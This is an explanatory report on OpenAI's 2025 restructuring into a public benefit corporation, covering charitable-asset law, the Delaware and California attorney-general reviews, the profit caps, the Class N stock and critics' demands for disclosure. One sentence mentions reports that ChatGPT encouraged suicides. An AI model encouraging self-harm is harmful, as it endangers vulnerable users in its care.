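# Nonprofit law scholars, state attorneys general and the transparency of OpenAI's restructuring

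## OpenAI's change of structure and the law of charitable assets

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory incorporated in Delaware. In October 2025 the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its old rights over OpenAI's business for special voting stock and about 26% of a new for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI calls the exchange a recapitalization. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, examined OpenAI's plans for more than a year. Each agreed, on conditions they made public, not to oppose the final plan.

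A charity holds its assets for the public's benefit, and the dispute is over whether the public learned enough to judge OpenAI's restructuring. Taylor (2025), OpenAI's chair, announced the closing in *Built to benefit everyone*. He credited talks with the two state attorneys general's offices for several changes and wrote that the public was better off for them. Campaigners who had fought the original plan agreed in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the outcome was a substantial improvement on it. But they could not tell whether the nonprofit had received enough, because OpenAI had not fully disclosed the economics of a warrant (a right to further shares) or the details of the profit rights the nonprofit gave up.

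### What binds a charity's assets

A charitable purpose is the aim written into a charity's founding document. A charity has much less freedom to change its purpose than an ordinary company has to change its line of business, because the purpose is "a binding commitment made to the public", in the words of Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre for nonprofit law at UCLA.

OpenAI made its commitment in its certificate of incorporation of 8 December 2015, a copy of which is attached to its California charity registration, the *Initial Registration Form* (2017). Under Article Third, the corporation exists to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that will benefit the public, and "is not organized for the private gain of any person". Article Fifth makes its property "irrevocably dedicated" to those purposes and bars any of its income or assets from benefiting a director,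 an officer or any other private person. If the corporation dissolves, whatever remains after its debts are paid must go to another charity or to a government for a public purpose. OpenAI later rewrote the purpose clause, and its purpose is now to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

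A charity may still sell what it owns, but it may not give charitable property away to private owners, and a sale below fair value is partly a gift. If a charity sells a laboratory worth $100 million for $60 million, the buyer gains $40 million that the charity held for the public. If it sells at full price, the proceeds stay dedicated to the same charitable purpose. Valuations are therefore very important in deals of this kind. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, the company's lawyers stressed that the assets it moved into its for-profit arm in 2019 were transferred at fair market value, based on an independent valuation that the nonprofit's board had sought. They contrasted this with *Lynch v. Spilman*, a 1967 California case about a nonprofit that had allegedly transferred charitable assets to its own members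 for nothing.

Even if it gets a fair price, a charity needs a court's permission to put its existing assets to a different purpose, and the attorney general must take part in the case. Chan Loui explains that the court applies a doctrine called *cy pres* (roughly, "as near as possible"), which requires that the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and that the new one reasonably approximates it. According to Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024), how strictly the original purpose binds the assets depends on the state and on any restrictions attached to them. They write that Delaware's courts treat a charity's general assets as devoted to that charity's own purposes.

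Much depends on what counts as a charitable asset. OpenAI's lawyers told California that the nonprofit's charitable assets were "principally" its equity interests in the for-profit arm. On that view, the charity loses nothing by trading its old equity for new equity of fair value. Chan Loui sees the nonprofit's purpose as "very specifically tied" to its control of the business. If that is right, a large shareholding could not by itself make up for the loss of control.

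A charity's directors have fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. They owe these duties to the organisation in light of its purpose, and they may not sacrifice that purpose to please investors or staff. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz apply this to November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him after almost all employees threatened to quit. The three scholars argue that the directors were doing their job if, as it seemed, they were worried that they could no longer supervise Altman or tell whether he was advancing the nonprofit's purposes.

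### Who can enforce the duties

Shareholders who think a company's directors have failed them can vote the directors out or sue them, but a charity has no shareholders. OpenAI's nonprofit had no outside members either. Under the bylaws it filed in California, the directors were the only members, and only members could elect or remove directors. The nonprofit's intended beneficiaries are too numerous and too loosely defined to act for themselves.

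State law makes the attorney general responsible for protecting charitable assets. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's *Government Code section 12598* gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. *Government Code section 12591* bars courts from modifying or ending a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party to the case.

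Delaware and California both had a say in the restructuring because OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and operates in California. California's law covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there, as the parties recited in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement that closed the state's review. OpenAI had been less ready to accept California's authority in May 2025, when its lawyers sent a letter that set aside arguments over the scope of that authority, and over which state's law applied, as not worth pursuing while the two sides were cooperating. By signing the agreement five months later, OpenAI accepted that the nonprofit "operates and holds charitable assets in California", and that a San Francisco court would settle disputes under the agreement.

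Anyone can petition an attorney general, but petitioners cannot compel action. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to step in. California can also let a private person sue in the state's name, as a "relator". Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor who now runs a competing AI company, applied for that status, and Bonta's office refused in April 2025.

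Musk was by then already suing OpenAI on his own behalf. OpenAI responded that the suit intruded on the authority of the two attorneys general, according to MLex's *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states’ authority over for-profit transition*. At trial, a lawyer for OpenAI's side told the jury that Musk had given his money without conditions, so he "does not have a charitable trust to enforce", Michigan Public (2026) reported. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and the judge dismissed the charitable-trust claim as untimely, according to Fortune (2026). The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Only the two attorneys general, and no court, had assessed the recapitalization on the public's behalf, so outsiders depended on what those officials and OpenAI chose to publish.

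### From laboratory to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with no products or revenue, and it relied on donations. According to OpenAI (2024), the company's own history of its structure, the nonprofit received $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, along with computing credits and discounts from Amazon, Microsoft's Azure and Google.

By 2019 the board had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power that advanced AI required, which OpenAI estimated would take about $10 billion. That March, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" subsidiary, OpenAI LP, to raise the money. Investors and employees could share in its profits up to a limit. For first-round investors the limit was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

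The nonprofit also kept control by owning the partnership's general partner, which had the power to manage the partnership. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors signed papers that put the mission ahead of their returns, and one agreement included advice to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

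Investors accepted the terms at first. But in December 2024 OpenAI wrote that investors providing capital on the scale it now needed wanted conventional shares and a less unusual structure. Under the plan it published that month, a new public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would no longer govern the development of AI. It would receive shares at a valuation set by independent financial advisers, hire its own staff, and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news that such a plan was coming.

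Chan Loui reports that under the terms of OpenAI's $40 billion funding round of April 2025, the company might have to return $20 billion if it did not complete the restructuring by the end of the year. She understood OpenAI's legal position to be that the restructuring would change only the nonprofit's activities, not its purpose, because the nonprofit would still benefit humanity by spending its share of the profits. She found this plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but not for one whose main activity was overseeing how a particular company built AGI. OpenAI might also have argued that its purpose had become impracticable because nobody would fund it under nonprofit control. Chan Loui replied that the purpose is for AGI to benefit humanity, which does not include being first to build it.

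On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The company attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice wrote more bluntly that the new plan followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Former employees and other charities had also petitioned both offices to block the first plan, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday, *OpenAI reverses course*. The reversal weakens the impracticability argument, because OpenAI later completed a recapitalization that kept the nonprofit in control, though more loosely than before.

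OpenAI did not restore the profit caps. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, and that OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He added that this was "not a sale". The company closed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025.

### Who owns the company and who controls it

At the closing, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake then worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Those figures imply that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

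OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit, in this case OpenAI's mission. Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance that benefit against the financial interests of shareholders and the interests of others whom the company's conduct materially affects. This duty is weaker than the one a charity's directors owe, because a PBC's directors may put other interests ahead of the mission. It is also hard for outsiders to enforce. Chan Loui notes that a typical Delaware PBC answers only to its own board on how, or whether, it serves the public good. The two states limited this freedom for OpenAI Group by requiring its directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security.

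The Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI Group's ordinary equity, which is not enough to choose the board. It controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N, which it alone holds. These shares let it appoint and remove all of OpenAI Group's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, to sell itself or its material assets, or, with some exceptions, to create other stock that can vote on directors. The Foundation's ordinary shares give it a claim on the company's growing value. In principle, it could sell most of them to pay for its charitable work and still choose the board. It could also give up the Class N stock, a decision that the California agreement leaves to the Foundation's own directors.

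The California agreement describes the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them. Not For Private Gain found the reason in OpenAI's corporate filings, which also let shareholders dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. At one vote per share, those other shareholders had 74% of the votes at the closing, so they could reach two-thirds with about nine-tenths of those votes. The Foundation would still choose the replacements.

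Some critics doubt that the power means much in practice. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. The dismissal of Altman in 2023 is some evidence that it had tried, but his return suggests that its formal power counted for little when employees were ready to leave. The new arrangement is also weak because seven of the Foundation's eight directors sat on OpenAI Group's board at the closing, so nearly everyone with the power to remove the company's directors was one of them.

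## What nonprofit law scholars said the public was owed

Three scholars of nonprofit law examined OpenAI's structure in February 2024, ten months before the company published a plan to change it. Ellen Aprill is an emerita professor of tax law at LMU Loyola Law School. Rose Chan Loui practised nonprofit law for decades before becoming the first director of UCLA's centre on the subject. Jill Horwitz, a UCLA professor of law and medicine, is the centre's faculty director and an expert on health organisations that converted from nonprofit to for-profit. Their article, "Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries: The Saga of OpenAI", explained how a charity was supposed to govern a business worth tens of billions of dollars.

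### Control on paper

In their own summary, *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, the three scholars explained that the nonprofit controlled OpenAI LP through a general partner that also managed OpenAI LLC, the subsidiary that took Microsoft's money. The nonprofit's board could therefore direct every part of the business, no matter how much capital came from elsewhere.

The scholars thought the weakness lay with the people who had to use these powers. Directors had to put the charitable purpose first, even though employees and investors stood to lose fortunes if the directors did so. The three wrote that the employees' threat to quit in November 2023 would have carried more weight if they had not held stakes in a company then worth $80 billion to $90 billion. The scholars also foresaw that a new board might dissolve the charity or rewrite its purposes to suit the business. Either step would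 normally require notice to regulators, but the scholars feared that state and federal offices with "depleted budgets" could not respond effectively. They called it "imperative that some government authority remain alert".

Chan Loui and Horwitz responded to OpenAI's plan of December 2024, this time without Aprill, in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025). They doubted that a court would allow the change, but they named three conditions under which the nonprofit could stop being the parent company:

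- It would have to receive fair market value, including compensation for losing control and a share in the enormous value that OpenAI expected to create. It would also need enough cash to operate.
- More than half of its directors would have to have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners.
- Its new work should include monitoring AI companies, OpenAI among them, and reporting on what they do.

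"The public is owed no less," they concluded.

Horwitz contributed the history of health conversions. In a late 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Chan Loui relayed Horwitz's caution that a couple of the foundations created by those deals are quite large but should have received much more. A large endowment therefore does not prove that a charity got a fair price.

### What control was worth

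Chan Loui thought the nonprofit could keep its binding commitment to the public because it sat inside one of the companies most likely to build AGI. She told 80,000 Hours that outside the company it could still make grants, but it would lose "the inside track to guide the work". She doubted that money could make up for losing what she called "a position that is rare".

She did not claim that the nonprofit had used this position well. Its accounts for 2022 showed about $19 million in assets, while investors valued the business at $157 billion, and she thought the directors might not be able to act independently against interests that large. She was open to a sale for a mix of cash and shares. Buyers usually pay a premium for a controlling stake, and she and her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had heard figures from 20% to 40%. She said the nonprofit's own lawyers agreed that OpenAI owed it such a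 premium. Estimates of the total compensation ranged from about $37 billion to about $80 billion.

These two positions are compatible, but they concern different things. A control premium is the extra amount a buyer would pay for the power to run a company profitably. The nonprofit's purpose might require it to delay a product or forgo a profit, and no buyer would pay extra for the power to do that.

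By April 2025 Chan Loui was looking for a way to avoid putting a price on the nonprofit's control. In Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), she said she found it very hard to define "charitable assets", let alone value them. The nonprofit could argue that everything came from its original donations, employees and research, but investors had since acquired claims that ranked ahead of its own. Ideally, she thought, the nonprofit would accept a minority stake and receive outsized voting rights over safety and AI development, including the power to stop something dangerous. She also considered the opposite, a complete separation at full value, after which a truly independent nonprofit could support another developer if it trusted that developer more.

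OpenAI's reversal of 5 May 2025 moved it towards her first option. Speaking the next day, in 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, she welcomed the promise of continued control but asked, "The words are great, but what's going to back that up?" She wanted legal documents that gave the nonprofit more voting or veto power than its shareholding carried, its own experts, and candid information about how the company was developing its technology. She also wanted a stricter test of independence, because OpenAI counted directors as independent if they held no equity in OpenAI, even if they had a large stake in one of its business partners. The attorneys general had most influence before the deal closed, she said, because afterwards they could reach the business only through the nonprofit.

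Her view of the money had changed too. In late 2024 she had asked how to compensate the nonprofit for both its control and its rights to future profits. Now she thought giving up the profits above the caps was "not a bad deal" if the nonprofit got enough in return, by which she meant real control over the charitable purpose. The Class N stock that OpenAI created that October separated votes from ownership, much as she had suggested.

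### What the old profit rights were worth

The recapitalization replaced the nonprofit's right to profits above the caps with ordinary shares. Suppose investors put in $10 billion, with returns capped at 100 times their investment, and nobody else has a claim. Under the old arrangement, they would take the first $1 trillion of profit and the nonprofit would take the rest. With ordinary shares, the nonprofit would instead receive a flat 26% of all profit, starting with the first dollar.

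| Total profits | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share at a flat 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | About $350 billion | About $350 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The flat 26% share pays more than the old right if total profits are below about $1.35 trillion, and less if they are above it. At that level, 26% of total profits equals total profits minus $1 trillion.

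The real caps are uncertain, and the answer depends heavily on them. Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that Microsoft's cap was 100 times its investment, which on $10 billion gives the $1 trillion used here. In Blackwell, Aguilar, Kohli and colleagues' *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a group of California nonprofit leaders relied on press reports of a much lower cap. They wrote that Microsoft's entitlement ended at $92 billion, about nine times a $10 billion investment, and that the nonprofit would get no more than 2% of profits until then. Wiblin had heard estimates of $200 billion to $1 trillion for the combined cap on all investors and employees. At $200 billion, the break-even point falls to about $270 billion. OpenAI's implied value at the closing was about $500 billion, which is well above that figure but far short of the $1.35 trillion break-even point for a $1 trillion cap.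 The comparison shows why nobody could judge the exchange without knowing the caps, although a valuation is not a forecast of lifetime profits.

The example also leaves out the value of control and part of the nonprofit's earlier financial stake. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in May 2025 that the nonprofit held a capped equity stake as well as the residual right, so it could have collected something before investors reached their limits. The Foundation, however, can sell shares long before trillions in profit arrive, if they ever do. New share issues could reduce its 26% stake, while its warrant could increase it.

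It also leaves out the odds of different outcomes, which may matter most. Wiblin pointed out that if OpenAI were certain to earn $200 billion, the residual right would be worth almost nothing, but a 1% chance of earning $100 trillion would make it worth about $1 trillion. A flat 26% stake with the same odds would be worth $260 billion. The old right would be worth a lot only if OpenAI were extraordinarily successful, and OpenAI's own account of AGI made such success sound possible.

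Chan Loui took the investors' fight to remove the caps as evidence that they also thought they might reach them. Otherwise, she argued, they would not fight so hard. This is suggestive, but investors had another possible motive. OpenAI's lawyers told California that many potential investors had declined to invest because the company could not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". An investor might dislike an unfamiliar security even if its cap was unlikely to matter.

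### The demands for answers

Outsiders could not settle these questions from what OpenAI had published, and in April 2025 two groups asked attorneys general to get answers. One was Not for Private Gain, a coalition that included former OpenAI employees, law professors and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. *An Open Letter* (Not for Private Gain, 2025), addressed to both states, listed six safeguards in OpenAI's existing structure and what the signatories believed would happen to each. After OpenAI's reversal, some signatories revised the list in *Update* (Not for Private Gain, 2025).

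| Safeguard in the old structure | Under the first plan (April letter) | Under the revised plan (May letter) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit ranks below the charitable purpose | No | No by default |
| Leaders owe a duty to the purpose that attorneys general can enforce | No | No by default |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the excess | Rumoured no | No |
| A majority of the board is independent | Unknown | Unknown |
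| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No by default | No by default |
| OpenAI will stop competing and assist a safety-conscious rival close to AGI | Unknown | Unknown |

"Unknown" meant that OpenAI had made no public commitment either way, and "by default" meant that Delaware law would not provide the safeguard unless OpenAI wrote it into its documents. The table therefore recorded missing information as much as it predicted outcomes. The April letter ended with 13 questions for the two states to investigate, including what alternatives the board had considered, which directors had conflicts of interest, and who would own AGI. The signatories also urged the attorneys general to request OpenAI's internal analyses of the expected value of profits above the caps.

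Not for Private Gain went further than Chan Loui on control, arguing that no price could be high enough for it. The signatories compared the plan to a nuclear safety nonprofit selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. They also noted that OpenAI proposed to exchange the nonprofit's economic interest for shares of fair value but put no price on its control.

In its May letter, Not for Private Gain argued that the nonprofit might not be able to protect the mission even if it could dismiss every director. If it dismissed one for favouring profit over the mission, the replacement would owe the same duty to balance the two and might have to make the same choice. The group therefore asked for a clause in the new company's charter that put the mission first. It also wanted the nonprofit to keep at least the powers it held under the old company's operating agreement,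 but that agreement was not public, so outsiders could not compare the nonprofit's old and new powers.

The California petitioners, led by the heads of the San Francisco Foundation and other charities, asked Bonta to sue and to seek a full accounting of everything the nonprofit had received, spent and developed. They said any valuation should include the right to control OpenAI and come to at least $97.4 billion, the amount that Musk and other investors had bid for the nonprofit's assets that February. They wanted the assets to go to charities fully independent of OpenAI, whereas Not for Private Gain called for the charity to stay and govern the company. The petitioners' model was the health conversions of the 1990s, when California regulators had demanded independent foundations funded at full value.

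### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's lawyers answered the California petition in a letter on 15 May 2025. The public learned of the letter because the journalist Garrison Lovely obtained it and described it in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025).

The lawyers' best argument was that the nonprofit was not selling control, since it would still appoint and remove the company's directors. They wrote that a valuation "premised on a change of control that will not occur" made no sense, and that the health conversions were irrelevant because they fell under a specific statute and involved nonprofits that became for-profit companies. They dismissed Musk's bid as a sham and offered Mozilla as a better comparison than the health conversions, since its nonprofit foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser.

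This is a good answer to the demand for a full control premium, because a charity should not be paid for something it keeps. But it does not answer the petition as written. Lovely points out that the petitioners described OpenAI's plan accurately on 9 April, when the nonprofit was still due to lose control. The reply also treats control as all or nothing, although the nonprofit was exchanging direct management of the business for the power to choose directors who, as the lawyers themselves acknowledged, had to balance the mission against other interests. Tyler Whitmer of Not for Private Gain told Lovely that the power to hire and fire directors was "a far cry from the direct control" the nonprofit had. After the reversal, the finance chief of SoftBank, a large investor, said that from its perspective "nothing has really changed".

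A valuation is also needed under the lawyers' other main argument, that the charitable assets were chiefly the nonprofit's equity. They identified those assets as its "capped and residual equity stakes" and said it would exchange them for "a substantial equity stake" in the new company. On OpenAI's own definition, the public needed to know whether the new stake was worth as much as the old ones, but the lawyers' letter included no figure for either. OpenAI could fairly say that it had not yet settled the details, but the public still needed an answer once it had.

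The petitioners' minimum of $97.4 billion, the amount of Musk's bid, was not a reliable test of whether the exchange was fair, because Musk was also bidding for control, which the Foundation kept. Luigi Zingales, an economist who signed the April open letter, argued in Chicago Booth Review that the bid set a floor, and Chan Loui agreed that the board at least had to address it. At the $300 billion valuation of April 2025, a 26% stake would have been worth $78 billion, less than the bid. By the closing it was worth about $130 billion.

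OpenAI's lawyers also suggested that the petitioners' arguments echoed those of competitors, especially Musk. Not for Private Gain, which had written separately, told Lovely that none of its signatories worked for a competitor and that it had taken no money from one. Answering the critics' questions about price and control required documents that OpenAI held, whatever the critics' motives.

In August 2025 the advocacy group Encode publicised another open letter, with seven questions for OpenAI on topics including the profit caps, directors' financial conflicts and the nonprofit's operating agreement with its subsidiary. When OpenAI then announced a $100 billion stake for the nonprofit, Public Citizen urged regulators to reject the plan "categorically".

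The final deal met some of the demands on control but did not end the argument over price. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), experts and advocates said the for-profit could still end up in control. Tufts Now's *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?* (2026), a commentary published after the Musk trial, argued that the 26% stake "requires an explanation" because it was far below what charities had kept in some earlier conversions. It described the Foundation as giving up nearly three-quarters of its ownership, which overstates the loss because investors and employees already had first claim on much of the profit. The size of the overstatement depends on the terms of those claims.

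## The two states' reviews and the conditions they published

The two attorneys general could ask OpenAI for documents that its critics could not see. Jennings opened Delaware's review on 9 October 2024 and then hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company. The Delaware Department of Justice says the review aimed to put the public safety mission ahead of the company's financial interests, keep the nonprofit in control, and get the nonprofit fair treatment in money and access to technology.

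In a letter of 6 December 2024, California deputy attorney general Christopher Lamerdin asked OpenAI how it planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit and what its assets were worth, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*. Lamerdin asked for a reply by 8 January. When The Markup asked whether OpenAI had sent one, Bonta's office declined to comment on a continuing investigation, so the public did not know how OpenAI had answered.

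After reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, the two offices also wrote to OpenAI's board in September 2025 that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. OpenAI gave formal notice of the final plan on 10 and 13 October. Its agreement with California is dated 27 October, and Delaware announced its Statement of No Objection the next day.

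### California's agreement

The California Attorney General's Office (2025) published its memorandum of understanding (MOU) with OpenAI in full. Six of its nine opening recitals concern OpenAI's ties to California, such as jobs and tax revenue. Paragraph 1 keeps the headquarters of the Foundation and OpenAI Group in the state, subject to their directors' duties. Most of the other terms concern the charity's control, its resources and the state's oversight.

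Paragraphs 2, 3 and 7 cover the Foundation's powers over OpenAI Group's directors, mission, sale and voting stock. The company also needs the Foundation's approval to issue more Class N stock, amend its governance guidelines, or change its certificate of incorporation or bylaws in ways that particularly harm the Class N holder. The Foundation keeps these rights only while it holds Class N stock. Paragraph 3 makes the company's mission identical to the Foundation's. It also preserves the Foundation's existing mission "as of the Recapitalization", so it is unclear whether the Foundation promised to keep that wording afterwards.

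Under paragraph 8, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. If further safety tests would delay a model and cost the company $1 billion in sales, the directors must ignore that loss when deciding whether to run the tests, although they could weigh such a loss against the public benefit in an ordinary business decision.

Paragraphs 9 to 11 cover the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and a separate contract must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, may not be a director of OpenAI Group, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly receive. The agreement includes the committee's own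 decisions in the term "safety and security" but does not define it, so much depends on how broadly OpenAI interprets it.

Paragraph 13 requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research, AI models and other resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

Other terms are meant to separate the two boards' work. Paragraph 14 gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who, like Kolter, served only on its own board. Paragraph 15 requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide who qualifies. Paragraph 21 requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in their duties, provided by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

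Most of the information that OpenAI must provide goes to the attorney general:

| What OpenAI must provide | To whom | When | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles | The public | No date given | 4 |
| A report on progress toward the mission | The public | At least once a year | 17 |
| The contract on the safety committee's approval right | Attorney general | Promptly | 9 |
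| Notice of material changes to the committee's authority | Attorney general | In advance | 11 |
| Meetings with Foundation directors | Attorney general | Twice a year | 18 |
| Meetings with senior OpenAI Group staff | Attorney general | Quarterly, or more often if needed | 18 |
| Notice of a change of control, mission, Class N rights or headquarters | Attorney general | 21 days before the Foundation consents | 19 |

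OpenAI had already posted the Charter on its website, so the annual report was the only new document the agreement required it to publish. Paragraph 17 requires the report to cover progress toward the mission but does not prescribe any other contents.

In paragraph 22 of its agreement with OpenAI, California agreed not to object to the deal. It relied on information from OpenAI, including the company's assurance that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The agreement contains no finding by the state that the price was fair. The promise not to object holds only if OpenAI left out no material facts, and paragraph 28 reserves all of the attorney general's rights. Paragraph 24 sends disputes to a San Francisco court, but the agreement sets no penalty for a breach. OpenAI cannot end the agreement alone, but paragraph 27 allows the two parties to end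 it together in writing. Nothing in the agreement would require them to tell the public.

### Delaware's conditions

Delaware published both the Statement of No Objection and a press release summarising it. Not For Private Gain and *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) both link to the statement on the state's news site and cite it by paragraph.

The press release lists eight commitments, which largely match California's terms on control, mission, safety, technology and separate directors. It does not mention the annual public report, the regular meetings with the state, the independent majority on OpenAI Group's board or the directors' training. Not For Private Gain's citations show that the Statement covers all four, so the two states' conditions are closer than the press release suggests. The release also promises Jennings "advance notice" of significant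 governance changes but does not say how much. According to Not For Private Gain, the Statement sets the same 21 days as California.

### A proposal to change the mission

Suppose OpenAI Group's directors want to replace the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity with a narrower one, such as building useful AI products. Paragraph 7 of the California agreement requires them to get the Foundation's written approval, and paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to notify the attorney general at least 21 days before giving it.

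If a complete notice reached the attorney general's office on the morning of Monday 1 March 2027, the Foundation could consent on 22 March at the earliest. A notice that omitted material facts would not start the 21 days. In the meantime, paragraph 20 would let the attorney general request more information and hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The Foundation would also have to give Delaware advance notice.

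The agreement gives California no express veto over a change to the company's mission. Paragraph 20 refers to the attorney general "making the determination", but does not define that determination or require the Foundation to wait for it. To block the change, the attorney general would probably have to go to court. The state could argue that the Foundation's directors were breaching their duty to the mission, or that OpenAI was breaking its promise in paragraph 3 to keep the two missions identical. OpenAI could reply that the agreement must allow a new company mission, because paragraph 19 requires notice of one. The Foundation might also try to change its own mission to match. Paragraph 19 does not cover this, although the general law on charitable purposes would still apply.

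Neither OpenAI nor the state would have to publish the notice. Outsiders might learn of the change only when the company filed an amended certificate in Delaware, after the Foundation had already consented. The two boards overlap heavily, so mostly the same people would propose and approve the change.

### Whether the conditions can work

The attorneys general defended the terms as real concessions. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the terms would ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritized safety. Jennings described "a long and intensive negotiation" that had put safety and security first.

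Not For Private Gain agreed in November 2025 that the safety terms were valuable. It said the states might supervise OpenAI more actively than before, because they now had specific promises to enforce and regular meetings. But it said it was regrettable that directors could still weigh profit against the mission in other decisions, such as lobbying. It also said it was unrealistic to expect part-time directors with no full-time staff of their own to oversee a company with thousands of employees. And it warned that the Foundation's warrant, which pays out only if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, might tempt the Foundation to favour speed over caution.

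The group welcomed OpenAI's renewed commitment to its Charter, including the promise to assist a safety-conscious rival close to AGI. A lawyer in Jennings's office had called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But Not For Private Gain pointed out that the promise to assist a rival would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

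The overlapping boards drew the sharpest criticism. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters. OpenAI says, in a passage Fried and Reiter quote, that shared directors help the mission and commercial success advance together and "avoid fragmented governance". That is a reason for some overlap, but it does not explain why nearly every director should serve on both boards. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, offered a better defence when he noted, according to Obsolete, that the Foundation's directors still owe a duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce.

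Obsolete also questioned whether directors Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo were independent. OpenAI counts all three as independent, but each runs a business that buys from OpenAI or could gain from its commercial activity. Together with Altman, they made up at least half of OpenAI Group's board at the closing. A stricter test of independence could have left the company without the independent majority that the states required.

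Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard, ask whether this kind of control works. They studied directors whom investors cannot replace and who can override investors for the sake of a mission. Such directors are usually criticized for doing too little, because the company needs investors' money and employees who own its shares. Fried and Reiter argue that they can also do too much, harming both the investors and the mission.

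Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 that board decided, over Unilever's objections, to announce that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold their Unilever securities. Unilever then gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently, against the board's wishes.

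Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's dismissal in 2023. They write that the directors acted at least partly on safety grounds and nearly destroyed the company, and that several safety-minded researchers eventually left. They conclude that the risk remains under the new structure, because directors may still put the mission ahead of profit and must do so on safety matters. Two cases are not much evidence, and Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors in both may have had other motives. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. Their argument is mainly a warning to investors. A charity's directors may have to let investors lose money, but they would fail the public if their intervention made AI less safe.

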